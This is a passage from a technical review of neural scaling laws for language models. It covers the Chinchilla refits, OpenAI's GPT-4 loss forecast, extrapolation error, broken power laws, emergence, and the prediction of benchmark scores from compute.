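With the refitted constants, Gopher's limited size added 0.05 nats to its loss above the floor, and its limited training text added 0.13. For Chinchilla, both terms are about 0.08. The total falls only from 2.00 to 1.97 nats, but by the same formula, a run that divided its compute well between model size and training text would have matched Gopher's loss with half its compute.

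### How sturdy the new rule is

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found another problem with the 2022 paper in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. The paper's parameter counts differ by up to 15.2% from those implied by the layer sizes listed beside them. But when they repeated the fit with three different versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed near the recommended 20 tokens per parameter each time.

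They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the recommended ratio but left it constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number made the ratio change with compute, because that number is a much larger share of a small model's count than of a large one's. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly like subtracting a fixed number, so the result fits Pearce and Song's diagnosis well.

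The advice still holds partly because the loss changes little near its minimum. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that the parabola method can miss that minimum even with perfect data, since the loss curve is not really a parabola. When they applied the method to the runs that Meta published for Llama 3, a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it put the best number of tokens about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. Yet they estimate that an error of that size wastes only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Gopher, however, was off by a factor of about four in both model size and amount of training text, which is far enough to be expensive.

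The robustness study has a limit, however. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the formula, which adds the size term and the data term as though neither affected the other. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, find that they do interact, since growing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects would suggest. They propose

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

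which reduces to the 2022 formula when k = 1. Fitted to the same runs, the two formulas recommend ratios of tokens to parameters that drift apart as compute grows, until they differ a hundredfold at the scale of the largest current models. Videau and colleagues report that theirs follows the measured optimum more closely.

If they are right, the 2022 formula alone does not justify using the 20-to-1 ratio at today's compute budgets. The ratio is better supported near Chinchilla's own budget, because DeepMind's other two methods do not use the formula. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also fitted the recovered data with a small neural network instead of an equation and got exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for text. Hoffmann and colleagues were cautious about extrapolating to larger budgets, because they saw the curve of best model size against compute bend downwards at the high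 end, and suggested that even smaller models might be best there.

### The missing floor

The two studies also give different exponents for how fast loss falls with compute, mostly because the 2020 exponent applies to the whole loss and the 2022 exponent only to the part above the floor. The 2020 exponent was 0.057 before its batch-size correction. The 2022 formula implies an exponent of αβ/(α+β), which is 0.155 with DeepMind's constants and 0.178 with Epoch AI's.

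Pearce and Song checked this with their artificial curves. They fitted a power law with no floor to small models, measured without embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. So data generated with an exponent of 0.155 or 0.178 can look much like the 2020 result. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and finds that nearly all fits without a floor give an exponent of about 0.05. Part of this agreement may come from everyone having chosen the same equation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports that, for a set of six public models, leaving out the floor nearly halves the exponent for model size and makes the squared error of the fit almost ten times larger.

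An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that Epoch AI's refit is exactly true and that developers always split compute in the best way. The loss is then

L = 1.817 + 1.673 · (C/10^18)^(−0.178)

Suppose a researcher who doesn't know about the floor has measurements from 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP and draws a pure power law through the first and last points. That power law has an exponent of 0.060.

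| Compute (FLOP) | True curve (nats) | Power law without a floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 10^19 | 2.93 | 3.04 |
| 10^20 | 2.55 | 2.65 |
| 10^21 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 2.01 |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.75 |
| 10^24 | 1.96 | 1.52 |
| 2 × 10^25 | 1.90 | 1.27 |

Within the measured range, the line is off by at most about 4%, and fitting it to all the points would halve that to about 2%. Beyond that range, the error grows quickly. At about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than two orders of magnitude past the last measurement, the line falls below the floor, the lowest loss any model could reach. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the line predicts a loss of 1.27 nats, while the curve predicts 1.90. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 28% and 15% for the correct token.

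A careful researcher might notice the bend, since the misfit reaches about 0.12 nats, several times the variation between repeated runs. But Pearce and Song found that when they left out the embeddings, the curve for small models straightened, and a power law with no floor then fitted it well. They suspect this is why the 2020 team chose the simpler equation. If so, the mistake of leaving out the embeddings helped to hide the mistake of leaving out the floor.

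The extrapolation in the example fails by more than the real one did. GPT-3 stayed close to the 2020 line at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, where the line in the table is already well below the floor. The 2020 line was a little shallower, and the floor of 1.82 was estimated from DeepMind's text and tokens, so it may not apply to OpenAI's.

The choice between DeepMind's constants and Epoch AI's also matters. Their predictions differ by only 0.01 nats at 10^21 FLOP, but at 2 × 10^25 FLOP DeepMind's constants predict a loss of 1.82 nats, almost exactly the floor in Epoch AI's refit.

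A fitted floor also changes the arithmetic behind Ord's complaint about poor returns. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute with Epoch AI's constants and about 88 times with DeepMind's, instead of a million times. But much less loss is left to remove. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the refit puts the loss only 0.08 nats above the floor, and the estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03 nats.

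## Tests of extrapolation: GPT-4's loss forecast and small-model experiments

The best-known successful forecast from a scaling law is OpenAI's prediction of the final loss of GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that the company fitted the curve

L = a·C^b + c

to a series of small models. Here C is compute, c is the floor and b is a negative exponent. None of the small models had used more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, using no partial results from it, and says that the curve gave the final loss "with high accuracy".

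The GPT-4 forecast extended four orders of magnitude beyond the measurements, while the comparison of GPT-3 with the 2020 line extended two. OpenAI says it made the forecast before the result existed, although it published the two together.

### What helped, and what OpenAI left out

OpenAI trained the small models with the same methods as GPT-4. Nobody can tune a run of that size by trial and error, so the company spent much of the project on software and optimization methods that behave predictably as models grow. The small runs and the large one were part of the same project, presumably months rather than years apart. Unlike anyone forecasting the AI of 2030, OpenAI didn't have to guess what chips, data or training methods would exist later.

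The choice of test also helped. OpenAI measured loss because other measures are noisier, and it did so on a large collection of internal code that was not in the training set.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* puts the compute of the models in OpenAI's plot at 10^(−10) to 1 times GPT-4's. The small runs therefore covered about six orders of magnitude, and the fit was extrapolated over four more. If the reducible loss fell at the rates in the 2022 fits, with exponents of 0.155 to 0.178, it dropped by 76% to 81% over those last four. A forecast that far out depends heavily on the estimated loss floor, so OpenAI probably had a good estimate of the floor for its own code, whereas Henighan and colleagues had lacked one for language.

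Outsiders can check very little of this. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training compute, the hardware, the training method and the way it built the dataset. The plot shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the text gives neither the fitted constants nor the size of the miss. Nobody outside the company can refit the curve, or find out whether another equation would have done as well. It is good evidence that a well-prepared laboratory can forecast its own next loss, but it is one result, reported by the company that made the forecast. (The same report forecasts some of GPT-4's scores on coding problems, a harder task that depends on more than the loss.)

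### Laws fitted to very small models

Small models allow a more open test, because they take little enough compute for researchers to repeat it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to models with 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. They used two sizes in between to choose their methods. From the largest fitted size to the test size, parameters grow eightfold and training text grows in proportion, so compute grows about 64-fold.

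Other researchers had concluded that scaling laws from models this small are unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning instead. Before training, a developer has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the batch size. The team varied seven of them at random, trying about 3,500 combinations across the four smallest sizes, and kept the best loss for each model size and amount of text. They also checked what would have happened with a smaller search:

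| Combinations tried at each size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

With the full search, the typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits per character.

Tuning matters so much here because small models are harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only four combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger. The measured losses will then be too high at both sizes, but usually by more for the small models, which should make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too optimistic. The mistakes in the 2020 fit also affected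 the smallest models most.

A larger search fixes the problem, though slowly for small models. Lourie and colleagues derive that the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of hyperparameter combinations tried and γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Halving the gap takes four times as many tries if γ is 4, but only 1.4 times as many if γ is 1, the value it reached in their larger models.

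Small models also take less compute to train. When training text grows in proportion to model size, the compute needed for a run grows as the square of the size. One run with a billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as more than 60,000 runs with 4 million.

Other choices affected the law's accuracy, but the law was still visible. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared error on the test models by 98%. The team tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable law. This is compatible with Pearce and Song, who traced much of the 2020 error to the parameter count, because they were explaining how to divide a compute budget, while Lourie and colleagues were predicting loss.

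### The floor again

The small-model law worked at 268 million parameters, but it would not have worked indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples, each with 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes, and fitted a curve to each sample. The curves were close together near the data but diverged farther from it, because their estimates of the loss floor varied wildly. The team warns that such estimates are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. Far above the floor, a small change in the measured losses can change the estimate greatly.

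One of their experiments shows how this can change a practical decision. Transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. The original design put them after each main step (post-norm), while later designs put them before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues fitted laws for both designs at 4 and 34 million parameters and checked them at 134 million. When they estimated a separate floor for each design, the fits predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond any they had tested, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they assumed a single floor for both.

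The team could not tell from the small models which assumption was right. They favoured pre-norm anyway, because it did better at scales close to the data, where the laws are most reliable, and was easier to tune throughout. That seems a sensible way to choose a design, but it would not help someone who needs to predict the loss of a model a thousand times larger.

### How random error grows with distance

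For a straight line there is an exact formula for how random error grows. Let u be the logarithm of compute and suppose that a researcher has measured the loss at K values of u. Lourie and colleagues set out the standard result that the line's prediction at a new point u* is a weighted sum of the measured log losses, in which measurement j has the weight

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here ū is the average of the measured values of u, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. Suppose that each measurement scatters around the true line independently, with a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the prediction is then σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which works out to 1/K + (u* − ū)²/S. A new run will have scatter of its own, so the standard error of a forecast for that run is

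σ · √(1 + 1/K + (u* − ū)²/S)

For ten measurements evenly spaced over three orders of magnitude, S is about 9.17, and the last measurement is 1.5 orders of magnitude from the average.

| Orders of magnitude past the last measurement | Standard error, as a multiple of σ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.82 |
| 5 | 2.39 |

The error grows surprisingly slowly, and extrapolating by five orders of magnitude only about doubles it. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies between runs by about 0.8% at a loss of 2.5 nats, which would make the standard error at that distance about 1.9%.

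But the formula holds only if the true relationship is a straight line, and in a long extrapolation the choice of functional form matters much more than noise. The earlier example fitted a power law without its floor, also over three orders of magnitude, and its prediction was a third too low a little over four orders of magnitude beyond the fitted range. That error is around twenty times what random scatter would produce. Extra runs inside the measured range reduce the effect of scatter, but they don't correct a wrong equation.

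The weights also show that errors in the smallest and largest runs affect the forecast most. For a forecast five orders of magnitude out, the largest of the ten runs has a weight of 1.16 and the smallest −0.96, while the two in the middle have weights of 0.22 and −0.02. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's loss 3% too high, the forecast will be almost 3% too low. An equal error in one of the middle runs would have little effect. Lourie and colleagues therefore suggest tolerating larger errors in the middle of the range and tuning more carefully at the ends, though they have not yet tried the full procedure.

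Spreading ten runs over six orders of magnitude instead of three also reduces the standard error of a forecast four orders of magnitude beyond the largest run, from 2.10σ to 1.56σ. The formula assumes the floor is known, so a forecaster who also has to estimate it will have a larger error.

### Judging a curve by the runs left out of it

Researchers usually choose the equation whose curve passes closest to the measurements. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) argues for the stricter test of fitting each candidate curve to all but the largest runs, then choosing the curve that best predicts those runs.

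Their main example is an image model trained on a Google collection of 300 million images. They measured its error on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and fitted power laws with a floor to the results for up to 500 million training examples, counting repeats. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 gave nearly identical curves. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions between one and two billion examples. Over a short range, as in the earlier examples, a different floor can hide a difference in slope.

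The difference matters when planning a larger run, because ten times the data removes 42% of the error above the floor with an exponent of −0.24 and 60% with an exponent of −0.40.

The choice of runs affects the answer too. Lourie and colleagues left out their shortest training runs because these fitted the law poorly. *Zero-Shot Performance Prediction for Probabilistic Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the fitted relation between loss and compute depends on which compute range and training curves a researcher uses. Predicting held-out runs is also a fair way to settle these choices.

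Alabdulmohsin and colleagues applied their rule to four equations on 92 tasks in image recognition, translation and language modelling. For translation, a power law without a floor missed the held-out loss by 17% to 26%. Adding a floor cut this to between 1% and 6%. They also proposed an equation of their own,

(ε − ε_∞)/(ε_0 − ε)^α = β·x^c

where ε is the error, x is the amount of data, ε_∞ is the floor and ε_0 is the error of random guessing. It allows for an early stage in which a model does little better than chance, and when α is zero it becomes an ordinary power law with a floor. It gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks.

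The test's obvious weakness is that it extrapolates only a short way. In most of the experiments, the held-out runs used at most twice as much data as the largest fitted run, whereas GPT-4 used 10,000 times as much compute as the largest model in OpenAI's fit. Held-out runs can reveal a bad equation with little compute, but the equation that predicts best at twice the data could easily do worse than others at a thousand times.

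### Power laws with breaks

All the curves so far settle into one slope. Some real results don't. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed a more flexible equation from astronomy, the smoothly broken power law. On a log-log plot it looks like several straight segments with rounded corners, apart from the effect of the floor. With one corner, or break, the equation is

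y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

where a is the floor and d is the position of the break. When x is much smaller than d, the bracket is close to 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. When x is much larger than d, the 1 inside the bracket hardly matters, and the whole factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁). The exponent has then changed from c₀ to c₀ + c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants.

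Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is little evidence for it. They therefore tested how well it extrapolated, using tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had assembled. It gave the best predictions on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next-best equations.

The results for the loss of language models are less dramatic. This table gives the typical relative error on held-out amounts of training data, for five sizes of model:

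| Parameters | Power law, no floor | Power law with floor | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.64% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 134 million | 1.43% | 0.15% | 0.09% |
| 262 million | 1.55% | 0.09% | 0.08% |
| 453 million | 1.65% | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1.07 billion | 1.71% | 0.17% | 0.10% |

Adding a floor to the power law reduces the prediction error by a factor of about 10 to 22. Also allowing a break improves four of the five predictions, but always by less than a factor of two. Breaks matter more for predicting performance on particular tasks. For one image model tested on ImageNet, the prediction error was 13% with an ordinary power law plus a floor and 0.7% with a broken power law.

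Caballero and colleagues also report accurate extrapolations of task performance to more than 100,000 times the largest fitted scale. But they already had the results they were predicting, whereas OpenAI did not have GPT-4's final loss when it made its forecast. In most of the Caballero team's examples, the fit also used measurements from the region around a break.

### Why a later break is hard to foresee

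A break leaves little trace before it happens. Suppose the exponent increases by 0.1 at the break and f is 0.5. At a tenth of the break's position, the part of the curve above the floor is only 0.05% lower than it would be without the break, which is far less than the normal variation between runs. At a thousand times the break's position, it is half as high as it would be without the break. With a more gradual break, where f is 1, the early difference would be about 1%, which a researcher might detect by averaging many runs.

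Caballero and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. They averaged more than a thousand runs at each dataset size, far more than would be practical with a large language model. Even so, their predictions of later results were accurate only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past the break.

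*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several quantities at once, such as parameters, training data, training steps and hyperparameters. Its equation combines broken power laws, with some terms that depend on several resources together and others that describe the limit a single scarce resource imposes. Further terms raise the predicted error when a model overfits or when a setting such as the learning rate is too high.

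They compared this equation with simpler versions of it and with existing formulas, including the one from the 2022 Chinchilla paper. Their equation predicted held-out results best on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. On loss data from the Chinchilla runs, which they got from Hoffmann and colleagues, the 2022 formula had a typical error of 1.7% and the new equation 0.4%. A simpler version that kept the breaks and the combined terms did nearly as well, also with an error of about 0.4%. This supports the finding by Videau and colleagues that the effects of model size and training data are not simply additive.

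The equation has many constants, but its advantage seems to come from building in what researchers already know about limits and overfitting, not from flexibility alone. Caballero and colleagues give good evidence for this. With enough breaks, their simpler versions of the equation can fit any curve that the full one can, yet they extrapolated worse on most tasks.

There is less evidence for long extrapolation. The 2026 paper's test at ten times the fitted scale in several quantities at once used a toy problem in which a small network has to work out which 4 of 40 binary digits determine the answer. The network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps. The equation predicted the later improvement accurately when each point was averaged over more than a hundred runs.

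Caballero and colleagues then repeated the exercise with simulated data that had no noise. They found that even without noise, the equation could predict the curve past a break only if the fitted points came close enough to that break. They give no general rule for how close the points must be. A forecaster with excellent data and a flexible equation could therefore still miss a change of slope several orders of magnitude beyond the largest run.

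## Forecasting task scores from loss and compute

Researchers extrapolate scores on downstream tasks because a loss forecast does not show whether a model will be able to solve a maths problem. One early attempt was far too pessimistic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. The paper's best model solved 6.9% of the test problems, and the paper estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40% if the trend continued.

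Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. A version with 62 billion parameters scored 43.4%, so the estimated parameter count was too high by about 24 orders of magnitude.

The trend came from versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model:

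| Parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

On a plot with only the size axis logarithmic, a straight line through the smallest and largest models rises 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The estimate presumably came from extending this line, which reaches 40% at about 10^35 parameters. The measurements cover little more than one order of magnitude in size, and the line extends 26 orders of magnitude beyond them.

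An extrapolation that long is sensitive to small errors in the data and to the choice of curve. With 5,000 test problems, the 1.5-point gap between the smallest and largest models has a standard error of about half a point from chance alone. Changing the gap by that much moves the estimate to about 10^29 or 10^47 parameters. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens near 0% and 100%, reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters when it passes through the same two data points.

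Nobody could build a model of any of these sizes, so a more careful fit would not have made the forecast right. However, Hendrycks and colleagues made it conditional, writing that large gains would probably need new algorithms, not just bigger models.

### What the line left out

Google built Minerva by further training PaLM, a general-purpose language model, on a dataset that included 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical content. The team preserved the formulas in these texts. The prompt for each test problem contained four worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. For the best scores, the team had the largest model attempt each problem 64 times and the others 256 times, then took the most common answer.

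| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, which is about 60 times its size. Voting added another 11 to 17 points without changing the model. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that voting helps because a problem has many possible wrong answers but usually very few right ones, so correct attempts are more likely to agree.

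The 2021 paper suggested that data could matter this much. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after pretraining on a large set of maths exercises, while a GPT-3 model 130 times larger scored 5.2% without them. Since one dataset could make up for a 130-fold difference in size, a trend fitted to size alone is a poor guide to future scores.

The effect of written reasoning on scores was harder to forecast. When Hendrycks and colleagues had their largest GPT-2 model write out its reasoning, accuracy dropped from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that early mistakes caused errors in later steps, and guessed that the method might help once models became more reliable.

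Their conditional claim may even have been right. A straight line through the scores of the smallest and largest PaLM models reaches 40% only at about 10^19 parameters, but a logistic curve through the same two points reaches it at about 4 × 10^13, roughly 75 times the size of the largest model. Even the 2022 results therefore don't show how much size alone would have raised scores.

### Why a smooth loss can give an abrupt score

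A maths solution is usually worth nothing unless every step is right. Suppose a problem takes k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of solving the whole problem is p^k. For 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Loss per step (nats) | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12.2% |
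| 0.95 | 0.051 | 35.8% |
| 0.975 | 0.025 | 60.3% |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next, as it would under a power law if compute grew by the same factor each time, but the score rises from almost nothing to more than half. One halving earlier, at p = 0.64, the model would solve about 0.013% of problems, or fewer than one in a test of 5,000. A researcher with models only up to that level would see no progress.

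Real problems are messier, since steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes notice a mistake and fix it. The sum is still useful because it suggests a better quantity to extrapolate. Taking logarithms gives

−log(p^k) = k · (−log p)

The right-hand side is k times the loss per step. If that loss follows a power law in compute, so does the negative logarithm of the score, which is then a straight line on a log-log plot. Under these assumptions, the sudden rise appears only in a plot of the score itself.

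### Emergence and the choice of measure

Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term "emergent" for such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Their examples include following a logical argument and understanding figures of speech. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that this definition is too broad because almost any human ability would count. Children, for example, start without language and acquire it over several years.

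Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps in performance come mainly from how researchers score the answers. As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recount, GPT models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only a perfect answer counted, but the jump disappeared when Schaeffer's team measured how many tokens needed changing to correct the answer. The team also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough measure.

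This explains the shape of many curves, and the 20-step example works the same way. But an answer with one wrong digit is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so a sudden rise in exact answers can matter a great deal even when the underlying improvement is gradual. Forecasting that rise requires an estimate of how reliable future models will be at each step of the task, which a curve for average loss on web text does not provide.

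The explanation also doesn't cover every case. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on small-scale experiments, survey the later literature and conclude that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones. Less strict scoring might smooth such a curve, but it would not explain why the larger models do worse.

The emergence claim has a bigger gap because it describes what happened without explaining why or predicting which ability will appear next. When every small model scores zero, the scores also can't show whether an ability is missing or is improving too slowly for the test to detect.

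### Extrapolating the logarithm of the score

To forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). The forecast extended three orders of magnitude in compute, one fewer than OpenAI's loss forecast. OpenAI also noted that results on a single problem could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

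Krajewski and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested a similar law on 12 benchmarks (standard tests that researchers use to compare models):

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests they first subtract the effect of guessing, using

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

On a test with four options, 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5.

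Under this law, accuracy is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute and rises fastest at 1/e, or about 37%. A straight line drawn through scores well below that, such as the MATH scores of 5% to 7%, will underestimate the gains from the next increase in compute, while a line drawn through higher scores will overestimate them.

The team fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The largest models had 17 billion parameters. The predictions missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law. The average miss ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

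Predicting accuracy directly also worked better than predicting a model's loss first. Many researchers use two stages, fitting one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy. When Krajewski and colleagues compared the methods, two-stage predictions missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average and direct ones by 1.5. They attribute the difference to errors in the first curve, which the second amplifies.

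These results are good, but they extrapolate by a factor of only 6.7, less than one order of magnitude. The team excluded runs that scored within five points of chance because they were too noisy, so the law cannot forecast an ability that no small model shows yet.

Whether task scores improve with scale also depends on the training data. Models trained only on C4's web pages stayed at chance on code and maths within the range tested. The main data mix was 15% code and 10% maths problems. Someone extrapolating from the C4 runs could easily have concluded that scale does not help with maths.

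### Predictable averages and unpredictable tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, had success with the two-stage approach. They trained 104 models and related the average error on a set of tasks to the loss by

Err = ε − k · exp(−γL)

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are constants to fit. As the loss falls, each further reduction of the same size lowers the error by more than the last.

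This formula predicted the average error of a model with 6.9 billion parameters to within one percentage point. The runs used to fit it took about a twentieth of that model's compute in total, but about 11 times as much as fitting the paper's law for loss alone.

The average covered only 17 of 46 tasks, because Gadre and colleagues kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above chance on it. This rule is reasonable for comparing training methods with little compute, but it removes tasks on which an ability might appear only at larger scale. Averaging also hides errors on individual tasks. If the predictions for the 17 tasks each missed by about 4 points and the errors were independent, the average would miss by only about 1 point. The team acknowledges that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

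In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the same models on each of the 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

The two results are compatible because one concerns the average of selected tasks and the other concerns each task separately. An average is often enough for a developer choosing between two training recipes, but predicting when models will be able to do one particular thing, such as design a circuit or find a security flaw, requires the curve for that task.

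The 39% figure may not generalize, because it comes from one collection of tests and from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the irregularity also comes from the tests themselves. Lourie and colleagues compared results on 10 of the tasks with those from another project and found three that behaved differently. On Commonsense QA, scores rose and fell in one project but improved cleanly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The software for another test had shipped with a faulty answer key.

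Better tests and a wider range of models would probably raise the 39%. Lourie and colleagues say that their finding applies to current practice and that better techniques might overcome the difficulties. For now, a forecaster should check that a task scales predictably before extrapolating it.

### When equal losses mean equal abilities

The same study found a problem with using loss to compare models trained on different text. It compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When the researchers measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve relating loss to score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed much better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training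 data looked better.

Loss predicts task scores much better when the training data stay the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that a model's loss on one body of text is related to its loss on another by a power law, and that the choice of pretraining data affects this relation more than anything else. Lourie and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer.

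That is a substantial reply to the argument that loss is not the same as capability. If it holds, a developer who keeps the data fixed and finds a design with lower loss can expect to reach the abilities that come with that loss more cheaply. But it does not show what those abilities are, and Lourie and colleagues concede that they are often hard to know in advance, because nobody can test a model at a loss that no model has reached.

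Loss is a less reliable guide to task scores in forecasts over many years, because developers keep changing their training data. For example, most of Minerva's advantage over PaLM on MATH, with one attempt per problem, came from further training on different text, so a curve relating PaLM's loss to its MATH scores would not have predicted it.

### Better predictors and a moving boundary

Average loss may also discard information that a forecaster needs. Two models can have the same average loss even though, for example, one is much better at predicting numbers and the other at predicting names. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed equation with a small neural network. The network forecasts a model's later test scores from its earlier scores and its predictions on 256,000 individual tokens.

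The researchers gave the network data from the first fifth of a training run and used it to predict the rest. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves fitted to average loss. The logistic curves had an unfair advantage because they used the true later losses. A version of the network that used only past scores, without any losses, also beat the logistic curves on nearly all of the main tests.

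Hu and colleagues argue that no simple equation fits every task, and these results support them, at least for short extrapolations. Their network uses a training run's early scores to forecast its later ones, over a fivefold increase in compute. Because it needs those early scores, it cannot predict the performance of a model whose training has not started.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked whether the relation between compute and scores stays the same over time. They collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, including post-trained models, which are trained further after pretraining, for example to follow instructions. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked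 it against models from the next.

The attainable score at a given pretraining compute barely changed over time on four of six benchmarks. On the hardest MATH problems it kept rising, so newer models did better than older ones trained with the same compute. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could score 54% on those problems. GPT-3, trained with about a third of that compute, scored 5.2% on the whole of MATH in 2021.

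The analysis suggests that maths is different because further training has more to add. Models fresh from pretraining score well below the boundary on maths, but already score close to it on tests of knowledge. The compute figures count only pretraining, so part of the rise probably comes from further training that the horizontal axis does not include.

The stable results are encouraging for forecasters, but they cover only short periods, mostly three months long in the main test. Zhang and colleagues also compared models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they did not test whether the curve would hold for much larger models.

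### Whether the scaling hypothesis can fail a test

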